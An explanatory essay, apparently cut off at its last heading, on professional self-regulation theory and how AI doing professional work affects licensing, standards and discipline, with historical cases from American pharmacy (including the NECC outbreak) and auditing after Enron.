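# Professional self-regulation and the oversight of AI that can do professional work

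## What professions control and how they lose it

Under professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation decide who may practise it, what counts as good practice and whom to punish for bad practice. Medicine, law, auditing and engineering all have some form of it, usually under powers that the state has granted them. The usual justification for granting these powers is that only members can tell good work from bad. AI systems now draft contracts, read scans and propose prescriptions, sometimes better than certified professionals do, which calls that justification into question.

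Professional self-regulation consists of licensing, standard-setting and discipline. A licensing board, often made up mainly of practitioners, grants and removes licences to practise or advises the state on doing so. Standard-setting defines good practice through codes, guidelines and the standard of care, which is the level of skill the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner. Discipline is the power to sanction members whose work or conduct falls short. The state backs all three, because anyone who does reserved work without a licence may be taken to court for unauthorised practice.

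### The bargain behind self-regulation

A patient has little way of telling whether a doctor prescribed the right treatment. Even the outcome is weak evidence, because some people recover under bad treatment and others decline under good treatment. Legislators are hardly better placed to judge. Economists call this problem information asymmetry. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* (2022), a book chapter on AI and how doctors review one another, describes the usual solution as a social contract. Professionals invest in expertise and commit themselves to the people they serve, and in return the state defers to them on what the work requires.

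The American sociologist Eliot Freidson divided the professions' side of this bargain into three claims, which Cohen quotes in full in *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest*. The claims are that the work takes such unusual skill that outsiders cannot evaluate it, that practitioners will work conscientiously without supervision, and that the profession will itself deal with the rare member who does not. Only the first claim is about knowledge. The existence of capable AI does not disprove the other two, which are about character and institutions, although software that checks every order in a hospital does reduce the need to trust that practitioners are conscientious.

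American states gave professions considerable control over licensing on the strength of these claims. Cohen found that in the early 1970s most statutes defining a licensed health occupation required practitioners to make up all or most of the board. In 23 states the law gave the medical society a direct say in appointing the medical board. Much of the demand for licensing came from the occupations themselves. In 1972 legislators in 30 states introduced bills on one or more of 14 kinds of previously unlicensed health worker, and professional associations were more often than not behind such legislation. But some licensed occupations did not govern themselves. Dental hygienists and nurse midwives had no seat on the boards that regulated them, which another profession dominated.

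In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) conceded that the professions' performance rarely if ever matches their claims. Hospital peer review, in which a committee of doctors examines a colleague's bad outcomes, is one example. According to *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, committee members hesitate to end the careers of classmates, friends and colleagues who refer patients to them, and some groups of doctors have used the process to drive out a competitor. One doctor treated this way, Timothy Patrick, won $2.2 million in an antitrust suit, after which Congress gave legal immunity to reviewers who act in good faith. Any comparison between professional oversight and a new arrangement for AI has to use this record rather than the ideal version of the bargain.

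### Abbott's account of jurisdiction

Information asymmetry explains why an expert should judge the work, but not why doctors hold a given task rather than nurses or pharmacists, or how doctors lose it. The standard account of how professions gain and lose work is Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, described professions as competing for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to a kind of work. In his account the system is crowded, so a profession can gain work only by taking it from another or by finding work that nobody yet holds.

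On this account, professional work has three parts: diagnosis, inference and treatment. Suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years and asks for three more months' supply. Diagnosis is sorting the case into a category the profession recognises, such as "pressure controlled, no side effects". Treatment is the action that follows, in this case renewing the prescription, changing the dose or stopping the tablet. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment when the category does not settle the action. For example, the last blood test may show that the patient's kidneys are working less well, or another clinic may have started the patient on an anti-inflammatory painkiller that interacts badly with the tablet. Most renewals need almost no inference but a few need a great deal, so it is easy to hand over part of the task but hard to hand over all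 of it.

Abbott defined professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", and the abstract knowledge makes a profession's claim to its work defensible. Anyone can follow a rule to renew a prescription if the last reading was below a certain figure, but the pharmacology that explains when the rule fails is harder for a rival to take over. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) adds a distinction that Abbott left undeveloped, between technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules and delegate, and indeterminate knowledge, the tacit judgement that comes with experience. A profession needs some of each, because others can take over work it describes wholly as rules, and it convinces nobody by describing its work wholly as intuition.

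They studied the Dutch dispute over whether nurses should be allowed to prescribe, using 13 interviews with the organisations involved and 34 documents. Doctors at first maintained that prescribing required medical knowledge and should stay with them. As that position weakened, they argued that nurses could prescribe in routine cases, which kept the difficult and prestigious work for doctors. The nurses replied that they were already prescribing, illegally, and had the skill to do it. The resulting law let certain registered nurses prescribe a limited list of drugs, within protocols and after a doctor's diagnosis. It also gave nurse specialists with a master's degree wider powers for a five-year trial from January 2012. The doctors' concession was sensible in a dispute with nurses, but the same concession is riskier with software, because vendors will offer to automate the kind of task that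 a profession has publicly described as routine and rule-bound.

Claims of this sort are settled in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law, and the answers can differ. In the workplace, the nurse may in practice decide on the renewal while the doctor signs a pile of forms at the end of the day. Public opinion is about who patients think should be entitled to decide, and the law specifies who may sign. Abbott argued that professions in the United States first gain standing with the public and then win legal protection through it. In the Netherlands, the nurses' everyday practice changed before the statute did.

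Professions rarely gain full control of a task, and most disputes end in a more limited settlement. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists Abbott's five limited settlements and matches several to real prescribing arrangements. The table applies all five to the renewal.

| Settlement | Who controls the task | Renewing the blood-pressure tablet |
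|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession alone | Only a doctor may renew |
| Subordination | The established profession directs the others | A nurse prepares the renewal and a doctor approves it |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | The established profession keeps control of the knowledge and lets others practise | Doctors write the protocol and nurses renew under it |
| Division of labour | Two professions hold separate parts that depend on each other | A doctor diagnoses and agrees a plan, and a nurse renews within it |
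| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession may interpret or partly modify what another does | A pharmacist queries the dose and the doctor decides |
| Client differentiation | Different practitioners serve different clients | Nurses renew for stable patients, doctors for those with several illnesses |

That review covered 124 publications and found that seven countries had introduced nurse prescribing. In most of them, doctors kept predominant control. In some, nurses prescribed independently from a fair range of drugs, which the review counts as equal and full jurisdiction, an outcome Abbott thought very rare. The review also found that nurses tended to gain more extensive rights where the push for nurse prescribing came from a concern with efficiency. Governments facing costs and doctor shortages were apparently more willing to override doctors' claim to control prescribing than governments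 with other motives.

An AI system can take the nurse's place in most rows of the table. If it drafts prescription renewals for a doctor to sign, it is subordinate. If it renews prescriptions alone for stable patients, as in a pilot in Utah, the arrangement looks more like client differentiation. Unlike a nurse, who belongs to another profession with a licence and a disciplinary board, software belongs to a vendor. Abbott's (1998) account of expertise in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* can include software. He wrote that expertise can reside in people, things or organisations, and things have held some of it for centuries, from printed legal forms to calculating machines.

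Abbott did not think expertise built into things had been much of a threat. Such things had reached only the most routine work, the relevant experts often controlled them, and they could not reproduce or change themselves as experts can. Organisations worried him more, because they handle work of every degree of difficulty and outsiders often own them. His reasons for discounting things apply less well to generative AI. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* that it appears able to take on professionals' interpretive and advisory work, and that lay people can use it without a professional in between. A vendor can also retrain a model on new data, though often with labels that practitioners supply. An AI product is in effect expertise in a thing that an organisation owns, so it combines the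 reach that Abbott feared in organisations with the low cost of a commodity. His more general warning, that "all the licensing in the world does not protect an occupation" once new knowledge changes its work, has held up better.

Abbott may have overstated how much professions compete. Cox and Corrall (2013), in *Evolving academic library specialities*, suggest that his emphasis on competition belongs to the 1980s and fits less well with workplaces that value partnership. They also note his view that technology more often creates work for professions than removes it.

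### Freidson on autonomy, Larson on the market

Freidson instead emphasised members' control over recruitment, training and the work they do, which he saw as defining a profession. He treated this as an alternative to control by customers and to control by managers or the state. To keep it, practitioners must stop clients and employers from hiring whomever they please and from judging the work by their own criteria. Freidson pointed out that occupations have no power of their own to do this, so an organised association has to persuade those who do, above all the state. The important question in the renewal is therefore who may judge whether the decision was good. If a hospital manager began to score doctors' renewals against a model's output, medicine would lose autonomy even if every doctor kept their job and licence.

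Autonomy also depends on the client. Freidson, drawing on John Heinz and Edward Laumann's study of Chicago lawyers, noted that lawyers in large firms have the most prestige but less power over their corporate clients than neighbourhood lawyers have over individuals and small businesses. Clients who are few, organised and rich make many of the decisions, even without new technology.

Magali Sarfatti Larson offered a less flattering explanation in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She argued that professions were a "project" through which reformers in nineteenth-century England and America set out to turn scarce knowledge into secure income and status. They tied entry to formal education they controlled, then sought a market shelter, meaning protection from competitors without the credential. Her point most relevant to AI, which she restated four decades later in *Professions Today*, is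 that knowledge alone was never enough to establish a profession over its rivals, even less knowledgeable ones. The state had to guarantee the shelter. She cites Matthew Ramsey's comparative history of medical monopoly, which found that a strong state could give a profession privileges before it had shown any technical superiority.

Larson acknowledges that the original covered two countries with fairly passive states, whereas in Germany the state itself ran the examinations. She adds that it treated each profession as united from the start, although that unity had to be created, and overlooked that the classic professions were mostly male and white. Freidson also disagreed with writers in Larson's tradition about economics, giving less importance to how much professionals earn than to how secure their earnings are.

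These explanations lead to different expectations if software comes to renew prescriptions as accurately as doctors do. Abbott would expect the task to move and doctors to retreat to the difficult cases while trying to keep control of the protocol. A follower of Freidson would watch who evaluates the software. In Larson's view, little has to change until the state withdraws the shelter, which it might do to save money rather than because the software is accurate. The efficiency pattern in nurse prescribing gives her view some support.

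### The argument from plentiful judgement

The case that AI undermines professional authority can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Professional authority rests on scarce judgement: few people can do the work, and only they can assess it.
2. AI makes that judgement plentiful.
3. An authority that rests on a scarcity loses its basis when the scarcity ends.
4. Therefore the professions lose the basis of their authority over licensing, standards and discipline.

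In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), the computer scientist Lovén disputes the view, widely held among economists, that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgement as the expensive complement. Lovén argues that a model that ranks job applicants, drafts a list of possible diagnoses or composes a legal brief is already supplying judgement, at a marginal cost near zero. Courts, universities and licensing bodies exist to produce judgement, so they now compete with the technology. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* had reached a similar conclusion about medicine four years earlier, predicting that once the technical complexity of AI exceeds doctors' expertise, "the logic underlying physician self-governance will collapse".

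Larson's history is a reason to doubt the first premise. If state protection created professional authority and knowledge was only part of how professions promoted themselves, that authority could survive the end of scarcity, or could fall while judgement was still scarce. The third premise confuses losing the justification for a monopoly with losing the monopoly itself, which can continue for decades without its justification. Freidson expected professional privileges to change slowly, and observed that even after revolutions they had returned in virtually every case. Lovén accepts that the law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed engineer to sign off a bridge. He argues that this creates an unstable position in which the supply of licence holders keeps prices up while the cost of the work collapses.

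The second premise needs the most care because it covers two abilities, doing the work and judging whether someone has done it well. The bargain behind self-regulation was always about the ability to judge. AI has made what Lovén calls "competent-looking" judgement abundant, and the effort needed to produce something plausible has fallen faster than the effort needed to verify it. If clients who receive ten confident answers instead of one are no better able to judge them, the need for trustworthy assessors grows. Whether professionals are the right assessors is a separate question that depends on evidence about how well people review a machine's work.

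Richard and Daniel Susskind, in *The Future of the Professions*, defend something close to the second premise. They argue that expertise comes in bundles that technology can separate. The renewal becomes a series of small tasks: reading the record, asking about symptoms, comparing the answers with a guideline, flagging exceptions, and sending the order. As Faulconbridge and colleagues summarise the Susskinds, paraprofessionals with much less training could then do work that experts do today, and where the system is good enough, anyone could. A licence certifies the whole bundle of expertise, but most of the separate tasks require only part of it.

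Pakarinen and Huising (2025), in *Relational Expertise*, argue that forecasts of automation wrongly treat expertise as something in a person's head that a machine could also come to possess. They conclude from a synthesis of empirical studies that people generate, apply and recognise expertise in their dealings with one another. A lawyer, for example, knows both the law and how to get a case through a particular court. A summary of the argument, emlyon business school's *What AI Can’t Know?*, adds the example of weather scientists who shape their forecasts to what each client needs. Such knowledge lies in ties between people, so it seldom reaches a training set. Somebody also has to translate a system's output for the person it concerns. Huising (2023), in *Relational Expertise*, told an audience concerned with health regulation that members of a profession remain accountable for advice even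 when it comes from an automated process.

Renewing a prescription is partly relational work. The doctor may know that this patient stops taking tablets when money is short, and that a phone call works better than a letter. The doctor would still have that knowledge after absorption of expertise, the point at which a product performs a task at or above the level that a professional credential certifies. But professional examinations do not test whether a candidate knows a particular court or patient, so relational expertise is a better argument for keeping professionals at work than for keeping their control over licensing. The point about translation is also weaker now that systems can converse with the people they advise.

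The argument from recognition is partly circular. On this account, patients trust a doctor partly because the doctor holds a licence. That is probably true, but it makes the licence a cause of the trust, and the state could give a machine a different mark of approval.

### What each role rests on

The conclusion is doubtful even if all the premises are true, because it treats professional authority as one thing. The three roles depend on different conditions, and AI affects each differently.

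Licensing needs a test that separates the competent from the incompetent. Professional examinations have done this by proxy. People who pass have usually also spent years in supervised training, so their scores correlate with abilities the examination doesn't test. Language models can pass without that training, so their scores are weaker evidence of those other abilities. Lovén describes this as a broken correlation between competent-looking output and underlying competence. The examination can still sort human candidates who sit it unaided, but it no longer shows that their later work, done with AI, will be good. Lovén suggests changing what the credential covers. A narrower credential could certify a particular AI-assisted workflow, much as a pilot holds a rating for a type of aircraft on top of a general certificate. Another could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they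 sign.

A profession's control over standards depends on knowing what good practice is. AI threatens that control even if no machine ever treats a patient alone. A hospital committee judges a doctor against the usual practice of colleagues and the published literature. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* points out that an algorithm may find patterns in patient data that favour one treatment where doctors are still undecided. The committee will then be reviewing advice based on patterns its members don't know. Peer review is also smaller in scale, covering by the chapter's estimate perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month in a hospital, while software that checks drug orders monitors thousands of inputs a day. But standards also involve choices about values that data cannot settle, such as how much inconvenience and expense a safer renewal policy is worth. Doctors' technical knowledge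 never gave them a special claim to make those choices.

Professional discipline requires a person who can be sanctioned. A doctor can lose a licence, an income and a reputation, and the prospect of losing them is supposed to encourage care. Software has none of these to lose, so it cannot take over the role of answering for the work, even when it performs better than a professional. That role survives wherever a licensed person still signs, but the signature may come to mean very little. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2026) studied experts who had lost the authority to overrule AI decisions but still had to present them to clients. Disciplining these experts for such decisions would punish people who could not have changed them.

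The alternatives are to regulate the firm or the product. Entity regulation licenses and supervises a firm as well as, or instead of, the individuals in it. Product regulation leaves approval and monitoring to a government agency, as with drugs and devices. *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* predicts that medicine will move towards both, with health care corporations answering for outcomes and the federal Food and Drug Administration approving algorithms while state medical boards lose influence. This shift partly predates AI. Abbott judged that by the 1990s malpractice lawyers were already disciplining American doctors more than the doctors' own boards were.

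## Pharmacists after medicines moved to factories

Pharmacy is the closest historical case to the absorption of expertise. A century ago American pharmacists made most prescription medicines by hand, but by 1970 factories made nearly all of them. State boards still license pharmacists, although the skill that once justified the licence is now a small specialism.

In compounding, a pharmacist mixes or alters ingredients to make a medicine for one patient. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives modern examples such as remaking a drug without an ingredient the patient is allergic to, or making a liquid version for someone who has difficulty swallowing pills. In the 1920s, compounding was the ordinary way to fill a prescription.

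The best series of figures on compounding is in *Towards a Greater Professional Standing* (Urick and Meggs, 2019), a history of American community pharmacy. About 75% of prescriptions needed some compounding in the 1920s and 1930s, 25% in 1950, less than 5% in 1960 and 1% in 1970. *Pharmacy Compounding Is Flourishing Once Again* (Pharmacy Times, 2005) gives about 60% for the 1930s and 1940s together, which is plausible as an average because the share was already falling. "Some compounding" is a loose measure that may include very simple mixing.

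Pharmacists still had work after factories took over making medicines. They dispensed 400 million outpatient prescriptions in 1950 and 1.5 billion in 1980, according to figures published by the National Library of Medicine. Compounding had not been their main source of income, and it mattered more to their standing as a profession. Urick and Meggs report that in the 1920s and 1930s, fewer than 1% of pharmacies made over half their sales from prescription drugs. Soda fountains were profitable, as was "medicinal" alcohol during Prohibition.

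### Federal law and the pharmacist's judgement

A pharmacist who mixed a medicine badly could harm a few customers, but a factory that made a mistake could harm many more. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer, S.E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 105 people died. As *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts, the outcry led to the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Manufacturers submitted their evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and state pharmacy boards had no part in judging it.

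The 1938 Act did not settle which drugs needed a prescription, and manufacturers decided this until 1951, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Carl Durham, Champion of Pharmaceutical Reform* (2016). Marks (1995), in *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'*, argued from the FDA's records that industry had proposed the 1938 rules on prescription labels, and that the agency then spent years trying to limit companies' abuse of them. This led to confusion at the pharmacy counter. Former FDA commissioner George Larrick recalled in Hopkins (1968), *An Interview With Mr. George P. Larrick*, that a pharmacist could legally sell one brand of a drug without a prescription but not another.

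Refills caused the fiercest dispute. Pharmacists and doctors had often handled them by informal understanding. In October 1948 the FDA's commissioner, Paul Dunbar, told a convention of retail druggists that once a pharmacist had filled a prescription, it was like a cancelled cheque. Whether to refill a prescription was much the same decision as the blood-pressure renewal, and the FDA was telling pharmacists that they had no authority to make it.

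The two main pharmacy associations split over the policy. Robert Fischelis, who ran the American Pharmaceutical Association, accused the FDA of wanting far more power than it needed to control amphetamines and barbiturates, and his association favoured state laws instead. The National Association of Retail Druggists at first opposed the FDA too, but by 1950 it was helping the agency draft a bill. Larrick told Hopkins that the powers of state boards and the professional rights of pharmacists were both at stake. He preferred local control in principle but thought the states could not act uniformly or fast enough.

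The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 divided drugs into prescription and over-the-counter classes, and allowed pharmacists to refill a prescription only with the prescriber's permission. Marks concluded that the manufacturers had persuaded Congress to adopt their version of prescription labelling, so the outcome was not a simple victory for the FDA over the trade.

The last step followed the discovery in 1961 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of newborns. *Pediatric melanoma*, an article that includes a short history of drug regulation, notes that from 1962 manufacturers had to provide studies showing that a drug was effective as well as safe. The table shows who made each judgement before and after these changes.

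| Judgement | When most medicines were compounded | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| How to make the medicine | Pharmacist, from the doctor's prescription | Manufacturer, under federal standards |
| Whether the product is safe and works | Doctor and pharmacist, largely from experience | Manufacturer's studies, which the FDA reviews |
| Whether the buyer needs a prescription | Manufacturer or pharmacist | Federal law, which the FDA enforces |
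| Whether this patient should have it | Doctor | Doctor |
| Who may dispense, and who loses a licence | State pharmacy board | State pharmacy board |

The federal government therefore took over setting standards for medicines, while the state boards kept licensing, discipline and oversight of the little compounding that remained. Larrick thought the move to factories was inevitable, because few drug stores could afford the equipment and controls that complex new drugs required. He was one of the officials Fischelis had accused, and he admitted he was "not unprejudiced", but his argument is hard to fault, because a corner shop could not have run clinical studies or tested every batch.

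### A new claim built on advice

By the mid-1950s pharmacists mostly transferred ready-made tablets from large bottles to small ones, work that came to be known as "lick, stick, and pour". Some wanted to advise patients instead, but pharmacists had written deference to doctors into their own ethics code. Under the 1922 code, a pharmacist was never to discuss the effect of a prescription with the customer, and labels commonly left out the drug's name.

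Urick and Meggs trace the change to a few experiments. In 1960 Eugene White, a pharmacist who had tired of selling lawn seed and paint, removed the soda fountain from his shop, added a counselling area and began keeping a record of each family's prescriptions. In the same decade the University of California, San Francisco, put a satellite pharmacy in its hospital, where pharmacists prepared doses for each order and answered clinical questions about drugs. This became known as clinical pharmacy, in which the pharmacist helps manage a patient's treatment as well as supplying the drug. By 1969 the ethics code put the health and safety of patients first.

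Pharmacists' knowledge gave the new claim a sound basis. Factories had produced so many powerful drugs that, in Larrick's view, the average doctor could not keep up with their dosages and dangers, so doctors had begun to telephone pharmacists for the latest information. For example, two doctors may each prescribe a drug that is safe alone but harmful with the other, and a pharmacist who keeps a full record can notice the conflict. In Abbott's terms, pharmacists were seeking advisory jurisdiction over prescribing after losing control of production.

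The sociologists Norman Denzin and Curtis Mettlin used pharmacy in 1968 as their case of "incomplete professionalization", arguing that pharmacists had failed to gain control over the drug itself and that commercial interests weakened their claim to be a profession. They wrote before clinical pharmacy had spread far, but later evidence supports much of their scepticism. A 2009 survey cited by Urick and Meggs found that community pharmacists spent 70–78% of their time dispensing and 8–11% on patient care. A Medicare drug benefit created in 2003 paid for reviews of patients' medicines, but it let other kinds of provider do them. Pharmacists had more success with vaccination. By the end of the 2000s every state let them give at least some vaccines, and in the 2014–15 season more than 22% of people vaccinated against flu had the injection in a pharmacy or shop.

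Pharmacists' training kept getting longer. Nearly all pharmacy colleges had a four-year degree by 1941, and the profession had fully moved to a six-year doctorate by 2005, even though most graduates who went into community pharmacy would spend their days dispensing. The scarcity argument does not easily explain this, because the scarce skill had disappeared decades earlier. Larson's emphasis on legal protection explains it better. *Cyberpharmacies and the role of the US Food And Drug Administration* describes a system in which only licensed professionals may dispense prescription drugs. The 1951 amendment took discretion away from pharmacists, but it also helped secure their role in dispensing by establishing a class of prescription drugs in federal law.

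### The New England Compounding Center

The division of labour between the FDA and the boards worked only if regulators could tell a pharmacy from a factory. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, held a pharmacy licence from the state board from 1998. By 2012 it was shipping injectable drugs in bulk across the country. It sent 17,676 doses of a steroid, methylprednisolone acetate, from three suspect lots to customers in 23 states, and clinics injected the drug into patients, mostly for pain. Fungus had contaminated it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives a final count of 753 cases in 20 states and 64 deaths. *Former Owner of Defunct New England Compounding Center Resentenced to 14 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, puts the number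 of deaths at more than 100.

Regulators had known about problems at NECC for a decade, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memorandum *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012). In 2002 two patients in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid, and an FDA laboratory found bacteria in four of 14 vials from the hospital. In February 2003 federal and state officials met to decide whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. They decided it was a compounder, which left the state to take the lead. The FDA's investigator and her supervisor recommended stopping production until the firm could show that it made its products reliably. Barry Cadden, the pharmacist who ran NECC, soon used the classification as a defence, writing that federal manufacturing standards did not apply to "a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer".

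The Massachusetts board was slow and then lenient. In 2004 it proposed a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer replied that a sanction could put the firm out of business by affecting its 42 licences in other states. The 2006 settlement dropped the reprimand and suspended a one-year probation on condition that NECC passed outside inspections. The inspectors at first found numerous serious gaps, then reported significant improvement, and the board declared the terms met. The board apparently never gave the inspectors' report to the FDA.

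After the outbreak, critics including the state's governor called the board too insular and too full of pharmacists, the Worcester Business Journal reported. The governor had asked one member to resign because she worked for Ameridose, a firm with the same owners as NECC. The state also removed the board's director for allegedly failing to follow up on a complaint from Colorado in July 2012, according to Drug Topics.

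The case is weaker evidence against self-regulation than it first appears, because the federal agency failed too. The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in 2006, then repeatedly delayed and finally cancelled further action, according to a House staff report described by American Medical News (2013). Its legal authority was limited and disputed. GAO found that the FDA generally could not demand records from a pharmacy that met certain conditions, and that between 2002 and 2012 it needed 11 warrants to enter compounders' premises. Two federal appeals courts had also disagreed about whether a 1997 law on compounding was still valid. Officials and pharmacy organisations could not agree whether making large quantities without prescriptions and selling them across state lines was pharmacy or manufacturing. NECC, which benefited from that uncertainty, claimed to fill prescriptions for individual patients,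 but prosecutors found fake ones in names such as "Michael Jackson" and "Diana Ross".

Criminal courts imposed the heaviest penalties. In 2021 a federal court resentenced Cadden to 174 months in prison. He also received 10 to 15 years in Michigan for 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Man Responsible for Deadly 2012 Nationwide Fungal Meningitis Outbreak Sentenced* (2024). NECC agreed to surrender its licence in October 2012, but the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Pharmacy did not formally revoke it until its *Final Decision and Order* of February 2020. The disciplinary case had been on hold for more than five years.

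Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which created a federal category for outsourcing facilities. A firm that registers as one may ship compounded drugs in any quantity without a prescription for each patient. In return, according to FDA's *Information for Outsourcing Facilities*, it must follow federal manufacturing standards, accept inspections and report harmful reactions. A licensed pharmacist must still do or directly supervise the compounding. This is close to entity regulation, because the FDA does not approve the individual drugs. FDA's *Questions and Answers Outsourcing Facility Registration* states that registration does not mean a facility complies with the standards.

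State boards still have the main responsibility for overseeing ordinary compounding pharmacies. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* (2018) notes that these pharmacies need not register with the FDA or report harmful reactions to it. The boundary is still in dispute. *Drug Shortage Compounding Patient Access Act of 2025* (2025), a memo from the association of state pharmacy boards (NABP), circulates a bill that would let pharmacies supply prescribers with certain drugs in shortage for urgent hospital use, provided the prescriber had first tried to get the drug from an outsourcing facility.

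### How far the comparison with AI holds

The history of pharmacy suggests that once a company sells the same expertise to everyone, a government agency takes over judging the product and the profession keeps control of its own members. The forecast that the FDA will approve medical algorithms while medical boards lose influence follows this pattern. But drug approval relies on the tablets sold being the same as the tablets tested. A vendor may change an AI model every few months, and an update that improves most answers can make some worse. The FDA could require a new trial for each version, but this would delay corrections. It could instead agree in advance on which changes the vendor can make, but it would then rely more on the vendor's own tests.

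A larger difficulty is that AI gives advice to individuals. Regulators approve a drug as acceptable for a described kind of patient, and a doctor then decides whether a particular patient fits that description. *Cyberpharmacies* calls this doctor a "learned intermediary", someone with the training to oversee a potentially harmful product. An AI system that renews prescriptions does the intermediary's work, so approving it would mean approving a judgement that drug law deliberately left to professionals.

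AI advice is more like a compounded medicine than a factory tablet, in that each answer is made for one person and nobody can approve every answer before use. The FDA accepted long ago that pharmacies could not seek approval for every compounded drug, and the 2013 law instead regulates how the facility works. A similar scheme for AI could include inspections of how a vendor tests its updates, compulsory reports of harm and a named professional in charge. It would be harder to run, because a laboratory can find fungus in a vial, but judging advice often takes another expert. NECC also illustrates the danger of scale. A vendor whose system advises a million patients one at a time could call this individual practice, even though a single faulty update could affect all of them.

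Doctors and lawyers may also have less other work to move into than pharmacists had. When factories took over production, pharmacists could turn to giving advice, which factories did not provide. By the 1970s, pharmacy computers were already doing part of this new work by checking prescriptions for interactions. Current AI systems can also explain a drug to a patient and answer follow-up questions, which is the work pharmacists hoped would replace compounding.

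## Auditors after Enron and with AI

Auditors of listed companies had nearly the reverse experience of American pharmacists, who lost control over the product but kept control over one another. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress took away auditors' power to set standards and much of their power to discipline one another. They kept the work itself, because every listed company must still buy an audit and only licensed accountants may sell one.

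A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company's annual accounts. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair in every respect large enough to matter to an investor. To reach that opinion, the auditor confirms balances with banks, reads contracts, watches staff count stock, and questions estimates such as the value of a struggling factory. The opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are fair but does not guarantee it.

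Investors rely on an auditor's opinion, but the company being audited pays for it. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client, and the investors who would benefit from the refusal will probably never learn of it. They see only a short opinion, not the work behind it, so a lenient audit looks the same as a strict one until the company fails. Freidson observed that rich corporate clients make many of their lawyers' decisions. That kind of influence is more worrying in auditing because auditors, unlike lawyers, are supposed to serve investors rather than the client. AI companies that pay outside evaluators to test their models create a similar conflict.

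### Firms that reviewed each other

Before 2002 the profession largely handled this conflict itself. State boards licensed individual accountants, as they still do. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national professional association, wrote the auditing standards. From 1977 it also ran a scheme in which firms with listed clients had another accounting firm review their quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, with members mostly from outside the profession, monitored the scheme. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, could bar an accountant from auditing listed companies, but it did not routinely inspect firms.

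The Public Oversight Board could not punish anyone, and accounting firms' dues paid for it. In 2000 the AICPA section that collected those dues refused to fund special reviews of whether the large firms obeyed the rules on independence from their clients. In January 2002 the board's members voted to disband in protest at the SEC's plan for a new oversight body, because nobody had consulted them about it.

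No large firm ever failed one of these reviews. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen publicised a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. The reviewers mainly assessed whether a firm had a reasonable system of controls, so a firm could get a clean report despite some very bad audits. But a quarter of a century without a failure also suggests that competitors were reluctant to condemn each other, since they faced the same legal risks and would be reviewed themselves. Hospital peer review had the same weakness.

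### Enron, Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron was a Houston energy trader that used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron corrected several years of profits in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. Clients left the firm when prosecutors charged it. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies that August. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

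WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the PCAOB, which sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine or ban firms and individuals. Only two of its five members may be accountants. The Act allowed the PCAOB to leave the drafting of standards to a professional body, but in 2003 the board decided to write them itself, starting from the AICPA's existing standards.

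Congress left companies paying their own auditors, but it moved the power to hire the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. The law created more reserved work too, because auditors of larger companies now had to give a separate opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. Larson's account of professions fits this outcome well, because the state strengthened the shelter around auditors' market even though they had lost much of the public's trust and most of their self-government.

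The old arrangements survive for other clients. The AICPA still writes standards for audits of private American companies and runs a peer review scheme. Similarly, in the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, inspects audits of listed companies, banks and certain insurers, while professional bodies inspect the rest. Those bodies inspected 1,252 audit files in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

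### What the inspections have found

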